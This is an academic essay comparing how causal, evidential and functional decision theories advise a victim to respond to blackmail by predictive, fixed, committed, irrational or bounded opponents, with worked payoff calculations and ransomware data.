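# Blackmail by fixed, irrational or computationally bounded opponents: what decision theories recommend

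## The decision theories and the structure of a threat

In game theory and decision theory, blackmail is a demand that one agent, the blackmailer, backs with a threat to harm another, the victim, for refusing. The threat doesn't have to involve a secret, so a kidnapper, a racketeer selling "protection" and a government issuing an ultimatum all count as blackmailers. Economists studied such threats in the 1950s as part of the theory of bargaining and deterrence. Philosophers took them up later, in a dispute about how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its choices.

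A well-known argument in that dispute is that a victim should refuse blackmail, because a blackmailer who foresees the refusal will not threaten. The argument requires an opponent whose decision to threaten depends on what this particular victim would do. Many opponents do not fit this description. Some threaten everybody, and others have committed themselves in advance, act out of rage, or cannot work out how the victim will respond. What a victim should do against them depends partly on which theory of rational choice is correct and partly on the details of the threat.

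### What makes a demand blackmail

Both sides have a payoff of zero if nobody makes a threat. The victim loses c if it pays, and D if it refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat. The blackmailer gains c if the victim pays, assuming for simplicity that the payment is worth the same to both, and loses k if it carries out the threat. That loss includes the effort, the legal risk and perhaps the secret that was its only asset.

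| Course of events | Victim | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; victim pays | −c | +c |
| Threat; victim refuses; blackmailer carries it out | −D | −k |
| Threat; victim refuses; blackmailer drops it | 0 | 0 |

The demand c must be smaller than the damage D, or the victim would have no reason to consider paying. The other conditions follow Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The victim's surrender must be the blackmailer's best outcome. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the blackmailer than either dropping it or never having made it. The victim must end up worse off than if there had been no threat, whether they surrender or resist and suffer the harm.

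That last condition separates blackmail from trade. A seller may also threaten to walk away, but doing so only returns the buyer to where they began. Otherwise the two look alike. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoffs as bargaining over gains from trade, since the parties are in effect haggling over the price of avoiding the harm, and any agreed price is better for both than the worst case.

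Whether a choice counts as blackmail depends heavily on the starting point, or default. Vladimir Nesov, in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, describes blackmail as a situation where someone else's decision leaves you with two options, both worse than the default. If the default were worse than both options, the same choice would be ordinary bargaining. Nesov then asks why the default should affect the choice, since it can no longer happen once the threat has arrived. People also disagree about what the default is. In Armstrong's example of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be the freedom of any country to station missiles on an ally's soil, as the United States was doing in Turkey. The standard thought experiments avoid this disagreement by stipulating that the blackmailer could have left the victim alone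 and that the victim would have preferred that.

### Why a costly threat is hard to believe

Suppose both parties care only about the amounts in the table, and each knows this about the other. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer loses k by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, and gets no money either way, so it drops the threat. A victim who can follow this reasoning will refuse, and a blackmailer who can follow the victim's reasoning has no motive to threaten. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible.

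*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener that cannot commit to carrying out its threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. It can carry out the threat only once. If doing so would leave the threatener worse off, the threat extracts no money. If doing so would benefit the threatener, the threat's success depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after the victim has paid.

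Yet costly threats do work in practice, and an older literature explains how. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that the maker of such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, before the event or after, but does have an incentive to bind itself, "because the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". If the binding is firm and the victim knows about it, the victim pays and the blackmailer never bears the cost k. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that actually being irrational also works, and gave Hitler as the example.

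Anger can make a threat credible without any binding device. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) analyses a game in which Ann can share, which gives her $7 and Bob $13, or grab. If she grabs, Bob can accept, leaving $17 for her and $3 for him, or punish, leaving both with nothing. Punishing costs Bob $3, so on the standard analysis Ann grabs and Bob accepts. Dufwenberg and colleagues then add frustration to Bob's preferences. He values an outcome at his own money minus the product of Ann's money, the size of his disappointment, and a number θ for how readily he vents it. If he was expecting $13, a grab disappoints him by $10, and accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him. Punishing is worth zero, so he punishes whenever θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected the grab all along, he is not disappointed and accepts, however large θ is.

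A threat announced beforehand can therefore matter even though it isn't binding, because it changes what both players expect. In the laboratory version, messages from the player in Bob's position shifted beliefs, raised the rate of costly punishment and deterred grabbing. The game involves deterrence rather than a demand for cash, but the player who moves last must decide, like the blackmailer, whether to pay to inflict a harm that can no longer bring in any money.

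### Three decision theories

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all tell an agent to maximise expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities the agent should use when it imagines performing an act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the three as variants of one formula. In the formulas below, V is the value of the outcome, a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, E means "expected value of", and the vertical bar means "given".

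Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to pick the act that maximises

E[ V | Act = a, Obs = x ].

The agent supposes that it has performed act *a*, updates all its beliefs on that supposition, and evaluates how good it then expects the world to be. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum this up as choosing the act with the best news value.

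Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one term:

E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ].

The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. The agent imagines something outside the situation setting the act to a. Whatever the act causes changes with it, and the agent's beliefs about everything else stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the same idea without the notation, saying that the probabilities of outcomes depend causally, not merely evidentially, on the option.

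Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the intervention but moves it:

E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ].

P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for its model of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when run on these inputs. The agent therefore imagines the procedure giving a different output, rather than its body moving differently. It also imagines every change that would follow wherever the procedure runs or someone has predicted its output.

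Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how the theories work. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in B if she predicts that the agent will take only B, and otherwise leaves B empty.

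An agent who follows EDT treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. Given that it takes only B, the box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so its expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, B is only 1 per cent likely to be full, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent takes only B because that has the higher expected payoff.

An agent that follows CDT assigns some probability p to B being full and holds p fixed, because its choice can't change the contents. Taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The agent therefore takes both, and the predictor has almost always predicted this and left B empty.

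FDT recommends taking one box, using the same figures as EDT but for a different reason. The predictor made her forecast by modelling how the agent decides. If the agent's procedure had a different output, an accurate model of it would have had a different output too, and the box would have had different contents.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind this reasoning subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, so that if the function's output were different, it would be different in both. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other displays. A fault in one calculator would weaken the dependence without eliminating it, and an imperfect predictor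 is like a calculator that sometimes makes errors.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's result, what the scribe writes depends on that result both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match does not imply subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

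This restriction separates FDT from EDT, though Newcomb's problem alone does not show the difference. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the textbook reading, EDT counsels against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. FDT permits it because a lesion does not run or model anyone's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider the example badly confused, and defenders of EDT have ways of resisting the verdict. The philosopher William MacAskill, who doubts that FDT is well defined, compares the three theories in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. CDT counts only correlations that the act causes, EDT counts all correlations, and FDT counts the causal ones plus those that would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

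A drawback of FDT is that its agents must reason about impossibilities. Logic fixes a procedure's output, so asking what would have happened if the output had been different is much like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for answering such questions, or for constructing the map G from observation, and their formula takes the map as given.

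### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

A blackmail victim usually decides after the threat has arrived, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses without seeing whether the predictor has filled box B. Gary Drescher's variant makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees what the predictor has done before choosing. The predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent looks and sees that both boxes are full.

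Considered as an act, the choice is between a certain $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking only B. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. The correlation that earlier led EDT to recommend taking only B no longer applies, because the agent already knows what is in B.

A policy specifies an action for each possible observation, such as "if B is full, leave A; if B is empty, take A". Before the agent looks, that policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Always taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000. Updateless reasoning means choosing the policy that looked best before the observation and following it whatever one then sees. FDT includes this kind of reasoning. An FDT agent does not use the sight of a full box to rule out the worlds where the box is empty, because whether it sees a full box depends partly on how it would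 respond to seeing one.

Updateless reasoning and subjunctive dependence are separate ideas, although FDT combines them. MacDermott and colleagues show this with an updateless version of CDT, which evaluates policies but counts only their physical effects. It recommends leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, since a policy settled beforehand can physically influence a later prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin running identical source code, FDT recommends cooperating, but updateless CDT recommends defecting because fixing one's own policy has no physical effect on the twin's.

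They also clear up a confusion about predictors whose forecasts the agent sees. If a prediction had to match the agent's actual act, an agent could make a correct prediction impossible by resolving to do the opposite of whatever it sees. This problem goes away if the prediction is about the agent's rule, meaning what it would do if it saw a full box or received a threat. Such a prediction can be correct even if the agent never sees the full box or receives the threat.

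Once a threat has arrived, a blackmail victim choosing an act compares losing c with risking the loss of D. A victim choosing a policy also considers how often threats would arrive under each policy, which depends on the blackmailer.

### How a blackmailer can depart from the ideal

The blackmailer makes two decisions: whether to threaten, and whether to carry out the threat after a refusal. The ideal strategic opponent is responsive when making the first decision, meaning that it predicts what this victim would do and threatens only if the expected gain justifies it. The limiting case is the blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's "mechanical blackmail" problem, who predicts the victim perfectly. A responsive blackmailer with poor information can guess wrong and threaten somebody who was always going to refuse, but its threats still tend to correlate with what victims would do.

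A fixed blackmailer threatens with the same probability whatever the victim's policy. It may send the same letter to ten thousand addresses, or ignore how any one recipient reasons. A reputation for refusing therefore does not reduce the number of letters.

A self-committed blackmailer looks the same at the moment of the threat but has a different history. Its behaviour no longer responds to the victim, but it fixed that behaviour because it expected victims to give way. Examples are Schelling's driver, who speeds up in full view of the other car until stopping is impossible, and a negotiator whose instructions nobody can change in time. Timing therefore matters a great deal, and Schelling warns that a show of disbelief or obstinacy has to come before the other side commits itself.

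An irrational blackmailer acts against its own interest, either when deciding whether to threaten or when deciding whether to carry out the threat. Someone might carry out threats from vindictiveness but choose targets shrewdly. Such a blackmailer loses k after every refusal, but threatens only people who seem likely to pay, and so is as responsive as the ideal opponent. The vindictiveness may be profitable, since victims who know of it believe the threat. In Schelling's example, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

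A blackmailer might threaten people known never to pay, then back down whenever they refuse. This blackmailer is irrational only in making the threats, and a victim who refuses suffers nothing beyond the nuisance. A blackmailer who is also irrational in carrying out threats will threaten the same people and then do the damage when they refuse. Calling a blackmailer "irrational" therefore doesn't specify which kind the victim faces.

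Being willing to do harm is not always irrational. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 not to blow up yours. For this person k is negative, so carrying out the threat serves their interest as they see it. Bob in the grabbing game is harder to classify, because he acts against his financial interest but not against his preferences once they include getting even.

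Finally, a bounded blackmailer, with limited time, memory or computing power, may want to threaten only those who will pay but be unable to work out who they are. It then relies on a cruder prediction, based on how people behave on average or on a simulation of the victim that it has to cut short. From outside it can resemble a fixed blackmailer, but better information or more computing power would change what it does. Ignorance need not be a handicap in a contest of commitments. Schelling observed that a party known to be out of reach of messages may gain by it, since the other side's commitment cannot deter someone who never hears of it. Similarly, a victim's resolve to refuse, however firm, cannot influence a blackmailer who is unable to compute the victim's policy.

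## A blackmailer who predicts the victim's answer

The case for refusing blackmail is strongest against an opponent who knows exactly what the victim will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an opponent in their mechanical blackmail problem. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the victim, and she has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and it will publish the information unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends the victim a letter demanding the payment. The blackmailer predicts the victim perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the victim would pay on receiving the letter. The question is whether a victim who has received the letter should pay.

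Here the demand c is $1,000. If the threat goes ahead, the victim loses D and the blackmailer loses k, both $1,000,000. The program makes the threat credible because the blackmailer can't drop it after a refusal. The outcome depends on her earlier decision whether to threaten, which she makes by predicting the victim's answer.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already posed the problem with different stakes in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their version, a researcher blackmails an AI system that trades on the stock market, having obtained its source code and built a virus that would crash the market. The researcher demands $100 million, and the crash would cost each side at least $150 million. The gap between demand and damage is smaller in this version, which matters a lot once the predictor can err.

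### Why CDT and EDT pay and FDT refuses

A victim who follows CDT takes as given that the letter has come and the program is running. Nothing the victim does now can change the blackmailer's prediction. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the victim pays.

EDT gives the same answer. The letter has already revealed the prediction, as the full box does in the transparent Newcomb problem. Given the letter and payment, the victim expects to lose $1,000; given the letter and refusal, $1,000,000. (With a perfect predictor there is a technical wrinkle. Refusers never get the letter, so "the letter came and I refused" has probability zero, and the formula assigns it no value. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves such acts out of consideration, so paying wins by default. If the predictor has any chance of error, however small, the comparison of $1,000 with $1,000,000 applies.)

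The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too. She knows that it is safe to threaten people who follow CDT or EDT, and she does.

FDT has the victim consider what its decision procedure outputs when the input is "the letter has arrived", and compare two hypotheticals:

- The output is "pay". The blackmailer, who models the procedure accurately, predicts payment and starts the program. The letter comes for certain and the victim loses $1,000.
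- The output is "refuse". If a letter came, the victim would lose $1,000,000. But the blackmailer predicts the refusal and never starts the program, so the probability of a letter falls to about zero, and the expected loss with it.

The second is better, so the victim refuses even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this ignores the evidence, since without the letter the victim would be choosing the output for a different input. Soares and Fallenstein picture the victim acting as if it can't tell whether it faces the threat in reality or only in the blackmailer's forecast. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a victim who refuses faces the threat only in the forecast, because the blackmailer never sends the real letter.

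Soares and Fallenstein point out that updateless CDT also refuses, for the same reason that it leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, so this result doesn't require subjunctive dependence.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

Perfect prediction is a convenience, and the argument survives without it up to a point. Let ε be the probability that the blackmailer threatens a victim whose policy is to refuse, because she wrongly expects payment. Suppose for simplicity that she always threatens those who would pay. A payer then loses c every time. A refuser gets a threat with probability ε and loses D when it comes, so the expected loss is ε × D. FDT recommends refusing when

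ε × D < c, or equivalently ε < c/D.

In the mechanical blackmail, c/D is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares first try an error rate of 0.09 per cent. A refuser then loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so FDT recommends refusing. They then say that the FDT agent pays if the error rate is 0.011 per cent. That cannot follow from their own method, because a refuser would lose only $110 on average, and a more accurate blackmailer can only strengthen the case for refusing. The figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.11 per cent, which gives an average loss of $1,100 and is just above the threshold.

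| Chance that a refuser gets a threat | Refuser's expected loss | Payer's loss | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

FDT recommends whichever policy loses less on average, so it sometimes recommends paying. With these stakes, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is extremely good at spotting refusers. The last row of the table uses the 99 per cent accuracy of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. That is far more than the 50.05 per cent above which taking only the opaque box is the better policy in Newcomb's problem, but it is not nearly enough to make refusing the better policy here, because a refuser loses a thousand times as much from a single mistake by the blackmailer as they would by paying.

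The threshold depends on the ratio of demand to damage, so for the same damage, a larger demand is worth refusing at a higher error rate. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, with $100 million demanded against $150 million of damage, refusing remains the better policy until the blackmailer wrongly threatens two refusers out of three. The most that a blackmailer can extract from an FDT victim is therefore ε × D, which is zero for a perfect predictor. A blackmailer who mistakenly threatens 1 per cent of refusers and can inflict $1,000,000 of damage can get up to $10,000.

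If the blackmailer also misses some people who would pay, and so threatens payers only with probability q, a payer's expected loss drops to q × c. Refusing is then better when ε/q is below c/D. A refuser's protection therefore depends on how rarely the blackmailer threatens refusers relative to payers, and a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that this ratio is small.

If a blackmailer threatens someone who pays with probability s, she expects to gain s × c and to lose (1 − s) × k. With c at $1,000 and k at $1,000,000, she should threaten only when s is above roughly 99.9 per cent, which puts a figure on the stipulation that she must be "quite sure" of payment. She can sometimes be that sure without predicting individual answers. If only one person in 2,000 refuses, she earns an average of about $500 per person by threatening everyone, including every refuser. A victim's estimate of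 ε therefore has to include threats from blackmailers who don't predict individuals.

At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, a few people who would refuse to pay still receive a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT tells these victims to refuse, even though the victims know that the blackmailer has misjudged them and that they are about to lose the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers recommendations of this kind insane.

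### What a binding commitment is worth

Victims who follow CDT or EDT pay once the letter has come, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that both would pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse. A CDT agent would do so because a commitment made before the prediction causes the blackmailer to predict refusal and leave the agent alone. An EDT agent reaches the same conclusion by asking what it would expect to happen given that it had bound itself.

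By the same threshold rule, an agent sure to face the blackmailer should pay up to c − ε × D for the commitment, since it expects to lose c without it and ε × D with it. That is $1,000 against a perfect predictor and $100 at an error rate of 0.09 per cent. The commitment is worth nothing at an error rate of 0.1 per cent or above, and worth nothing or less once the letter has arrived. An FDT agent never needs the commitment, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act.

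This narrows the practical disagreement between FDT and CDT. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, published an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent held that FDT gives the best plan beforehand, but that an agent who has learned its situation should do what is best from there, as CDT advises. Soares answered that anyone able to make and keep commitments should commit now to behaving as FDT recommends in every problem that begins in the future, and that CDT agents ought to agree. On that view, a CDT agent with foresight and willpower would also refuse the mechanical blackmailer. The theories still disagree about victims who had never thought about blackmail before receiving the letter.

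They also disagree when the prediction is based on information from before the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a case, which they call retro blackmail, with the same $100 million demand and $150 million damage. The researcher copies the trading system's original source code. The system then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the copied code to predict whether the system will take it.

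A system that follows CDT declines the rewrite. Its decision has no physical effect on the code the researcher already holds, so it treats the prediction as settled. If it is certain the researcher will predict that it pays, it expects the virus to arrive whatever it does, and being unable to pay would then cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Updateless CDT also pays the blackmailer, because it too counts only physical effects. To refuse, the system has to recognise that the copied code runs the same reasoning as its own and will reach the same conclusion. This relationship is called subjunctive dependence, and the simpler blackmail problem did not require the system to recognise it.

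### A letter that carries news

EDT and CDT agree about the mechanical blackmail but disagree about another of Soares and Fallenstein's problems, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell as XOR blackmail. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it because either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter.

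In *termite dilemma*, a short forum entry on the problem, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, and he is right under the definition used so far. The sender did not put the termites there, cannot remove them, and does not threaten to do anything if the owner refuses. The sender offers only information, and that information depends on the owner's policy. In his exchange with the correspondent, Soares lays out four conceivable worlds, according to whether the house has termites and whether the letter comes. The owner's policy determines which two can occur.

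| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An owner who follows EDT pays. Given that she has received the letter, she must be in the top right cell if she pays, with a loss of $1,000, and in the bottom left if she refuses, with a loss of $1,000,000. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay do lose far less than those who refuse, but the comparison is misleading because payers receive the letter only when their houses are sound, and refusers only when theirs are infested.

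Comparing the rows avoids this distortion. If the probability of termites is p, a payer's expected loss is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), and a refuser's is $1,000,000 × p. With p at 10 per cent, that is $100,900 against $100,000. The difference is much larger in the original version of the problem, which is about a corporate scandal instead of termites. A scandal has a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring and would lose the company $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. On average, refusers lose $600,000 and payers lose $100.2 million, because payers also receive the letter in the 99.6 per cent of cases where there is no scandal.

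CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, though they imagine the alternative differently. A CDT owner with termites and a letter thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would be $1,000 poorer. This assumes that a predictor who never errs would have made an error. An FDT owner thinks that if she were the kind to pay, she would still have had termites but no letter would have come. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) write the FDT calculation as a sum over four worlds and subtract $1,000 for a payer in all of them, including the one where no letter arrives. In Soares's own account, a payer loses the $1,000 only when the letter comes. This fits the story better, and FDT still recommends refusing.

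Near-perfect prediction matters much less here than in the mechanical blackmail. Soares says the problem works with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and probably even 51 per cent if termites cost enough compared with the payment. For example, if the prior chance of termites is 10 per cent and the predictor is right 51 per cent of the time, an owner who receives a letter and refuses should put the chance of termites at 10.37 per cent, and one who pays should put it at 9.65 per cent. That difference of 0.72 percentage points is worth about $7,200 to an EDT owner, who will therefore pay the $1,000.

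The correspondent in the MIRI exchange found paying tempting. If the predictor is infallible and the owner pays after receiving the letter, the house must be free of termites. The correspondent therefore suggested that perhaps the best plan beforehand is never to pay, while the best response to an actual letter is to pay. Soares denied the second part because paying never affects the termites, only the circumstances in which letters arrive. He said that a predictor considering whether to send a letter to a termite-free house has to imagine the owner reading it there. If the owner would refuse to pay, the letter would be false, so an honest predictor can't send it. An owner who refuses therefore gets letters only when she has termites, and Yudkowsky points out that they give her a free warning.

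### Can a defender of EDT escape?

According to the tickle defence, a familiar defence of EDT, an agent who knows its own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from its act, so the troublesome correlation disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence fails here because the letter links termites directly to whether the owner pays. Even an EDT owner who knows herself perfectly and is already sure that she will pay still prefers the news that goes with paying.

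Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, instead considers a predictor that works by simulating the agent. The simulation would be useless if the simulated agent could tell that it was simulated, so an agent reading the letter can't be sure that it is the real one. This uncertainty makes its reasoning "more updateless", as Treutlein puts it. Refusing is also no longer proof of bad news, because a simulated agent that refuses reads the letter whether or not anything is wrong.

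How far this helps depends on the stakes. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, and the agent gives each occasion on which it might be reading the letter a probability proportional to that of the world in which it occurs. With the scandal figures, refusing now implies about a 0.8 per cent chance of scandal and paying about 0.2 per cent. The difference is worth $900,000, far less than the $100 million demanded, so the EDT agent refuses. With a 10 per cent chance of termites, the figures are about 18 per cent for refusing and 5 per cent for paying. That difference is worth about $129,000 to the owner, so she still sends the $1,000. Other ways of handling uncertainty about one's own position give different answers. If the predictor forecasts from past behaviour without simulating anyone, the agent cannot be a simulation.

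A commenter on the forum post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* defended EDT by arguing that blackmail is in essence a violent attack, and that losing to someone who targets EDT agents discredits EDT no more than losing to someone who targets CDT agents would discredit CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this by distinguishing fair problems from unfair ones. A problem is unfair if agents do worse because of the theory they use, and fair if their outcomes depend only on what they do or would do. They admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. But the sender of the termite letter looks only at whether the owner would pay, so an EDT owner who refused for any reason would stop getting letters about sound houses.

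The older complaint against EDT, made by the philosopher David Lewis in 1981, is that it recommends managing the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the XOR problem supports the charge, but they prefer an example with no exotic predictor, in which a prisoner pays a dollar to rig a light that signals whether his captors will torture him. They also report a reply from Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. The homeowner's mistake is subtler. She correctly believes that if she pays after receiving the letter, her house is sound, but it was already sound before she opened the envelope, so she spends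 $1,000 without changing its condition.

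## A blackmailer who threatens everyone alike

The senders of the blackmail letter and the termite letter both predict the victim's answer before they send anything. A fixed blackmailer makes no such prediction. It threatens everyone on its list, spares those who pay, and harms those who refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying prevents the harm, but the victim's policy doesn't affect whether the letter comes.

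Suppose the letter reaches any given person with probability f. Someone with a policy of paying expects to lose f × c, and someone with a policy of refusing expects to lose f × D. Because f is the same for both, paying is better whenever c is below D. If the payment c is $1,000, the damage D is $1,000,000 and the letter reaches one person in ten, payers lose $100 on average and refusers lose $100,000.

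All three theories give this answer. A CDT victim takes the letter as given and compares c with D. An EDT victim does the same, because once the letter has come, her response gives no further evidence about the blackmailer. An FDT victim imagines her decision procedure giving a different output and asks what else would change. In the mechanical blackmail, the letter would not have been sent. Here the blackmailer never modelled her procedure, so the letter would still come, and her output would only change whether she loses c or D. Yudkowsky and Soares give the general rule that the three formulas agree whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision procedure that produces the act.

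From the victim's position, a script resembles a river that sometimes floods, and refusing to buy sandbags won't make the river rise less often.

### Reasons to refuse that every theory accepts

A victim of a script may still have good reasons to refuse that are unrelated to prediction. For example, paying may not prevent the harm. If the blackmailer harms refusers with probability h and payers with probability r, paying reduces the expected damage by (h − r) × D, so it makes sense only if the payment c is smaller than that. If the threat is a bluff, h is zero and nobody should pay.

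Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, shows that r can be well above zero. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) warned that some victims who paid never received the keys to unlock their data. According to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), a police operation against the LockBit gang found that criminals often keep stolen data after the victim pays. If paying cuts the chance of harm from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, paying is worth at most 40 per cent of D.

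A blackmailer who receives one payment may ask for another. According to figures from the security company Proofpoint, reported by SC Media, 58 per cent of extorted British organisations paid, and 22 per cent of those faced further extortion. If every payment brings a 22 per cent chance of another demand of the same size, the expected total is c/(1 − 0.22), or about 1.28 times the original demand. That would rarely change the decision when the damage is a thousand times the demand. The 22 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of paying, because attackers may also return to organisations that refused.

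Ransom payments also embolden criminals to attack other organisations and make ransomware look lucrative, which the FBI's *High-Impact Ransomware Attacks Threaten U.S. Businesses And Organizations* gives as a reason not to pay. This reason matters only to a victim who cares about those organisations or expects to be among the next targets.

Finally, *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost much more than $10,000 if it leads others to make threats. A reputation for refusing helps only against responsive blackmailers, and it can be hard to control. In the comments on a 2014 forum post, *Blackmail, continued*, a Finnish doctor describes relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless an elderly patient goes straight from hospital to a nursing home. The doctor had never given in and had suffered only some badmouthing. But relatives sometimes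 wanted what the doctor already thought was medically right, and agreeing could look like giving in.

If g is the total of these later costs, a victim facing a credible script should refuse when c + g exceeds D. If the threatened damage is $1,000,000, g would have to exceed $999,000 for a $1,000 demand and $700,000 for a $300,000 demand. These costs result from the choice, so CDT counts them just as EDT and FDT do. Comparing the theories requires removing these costs, which is why thought experiments about blackmail usually stipulate a single private threat to somebody who will never face another.

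### When only some blackmailers are fixed

A real victim seldom knows which kind of blackmailer has written. Suppose that a share s of blackmailers is fixed and always threatens, and that the rest predict perfectly and threaten only people who would pay. A payer gets a threat from either kind and loses c. A refuser gets one only from the fixed kind, and so loses s × D on average. FDT recommends refusing when

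s × D < c, or equivalently s < c/D.

This is the same threshold as for a predictor that sometimes errs, except that the share of fixed blackmailers replaces the error rate. The table shows what FDT recommends when the damage is $1,000,000.

| Demand | Refuse if the fixed share is below | 0.01% fixed (refuser loses $100) | 1% fixed (refuser loses $10,000) | 40% fixed (refuser loses $400,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
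| $1 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| $300,000 | 30% | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Once the letter has arrived, CDT and EDT recommend paying in all nine cases. FDT's advice depends on the size of the demand. If 1 per cent of blackmailers are fixed, a perfect predictor can safely demand $9,999 from an FDT victim, so a few fixed blackmailers allow the others to extract money too.

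The share s should be a share of threats rather than of blackmailers, because the choice depends on how many of the threats a payer receives would still have come if that person's policy had been to refuse. The two shares can differ widely. A script can send threats with far less effort than a blackmailer who studies each target, so fixed blackmailers may be rare and still account for most of the threats. If one mass mailer writes to 10,000 people, and 99 predictors each write to ten people they know will pay, the mass mailer is 1 per cent of the blackmailers but sends about 91 per cent of the letters. For a $300,000 demand, refusing would be better if s were 1 per cent, but paying is better at 91 per cent.

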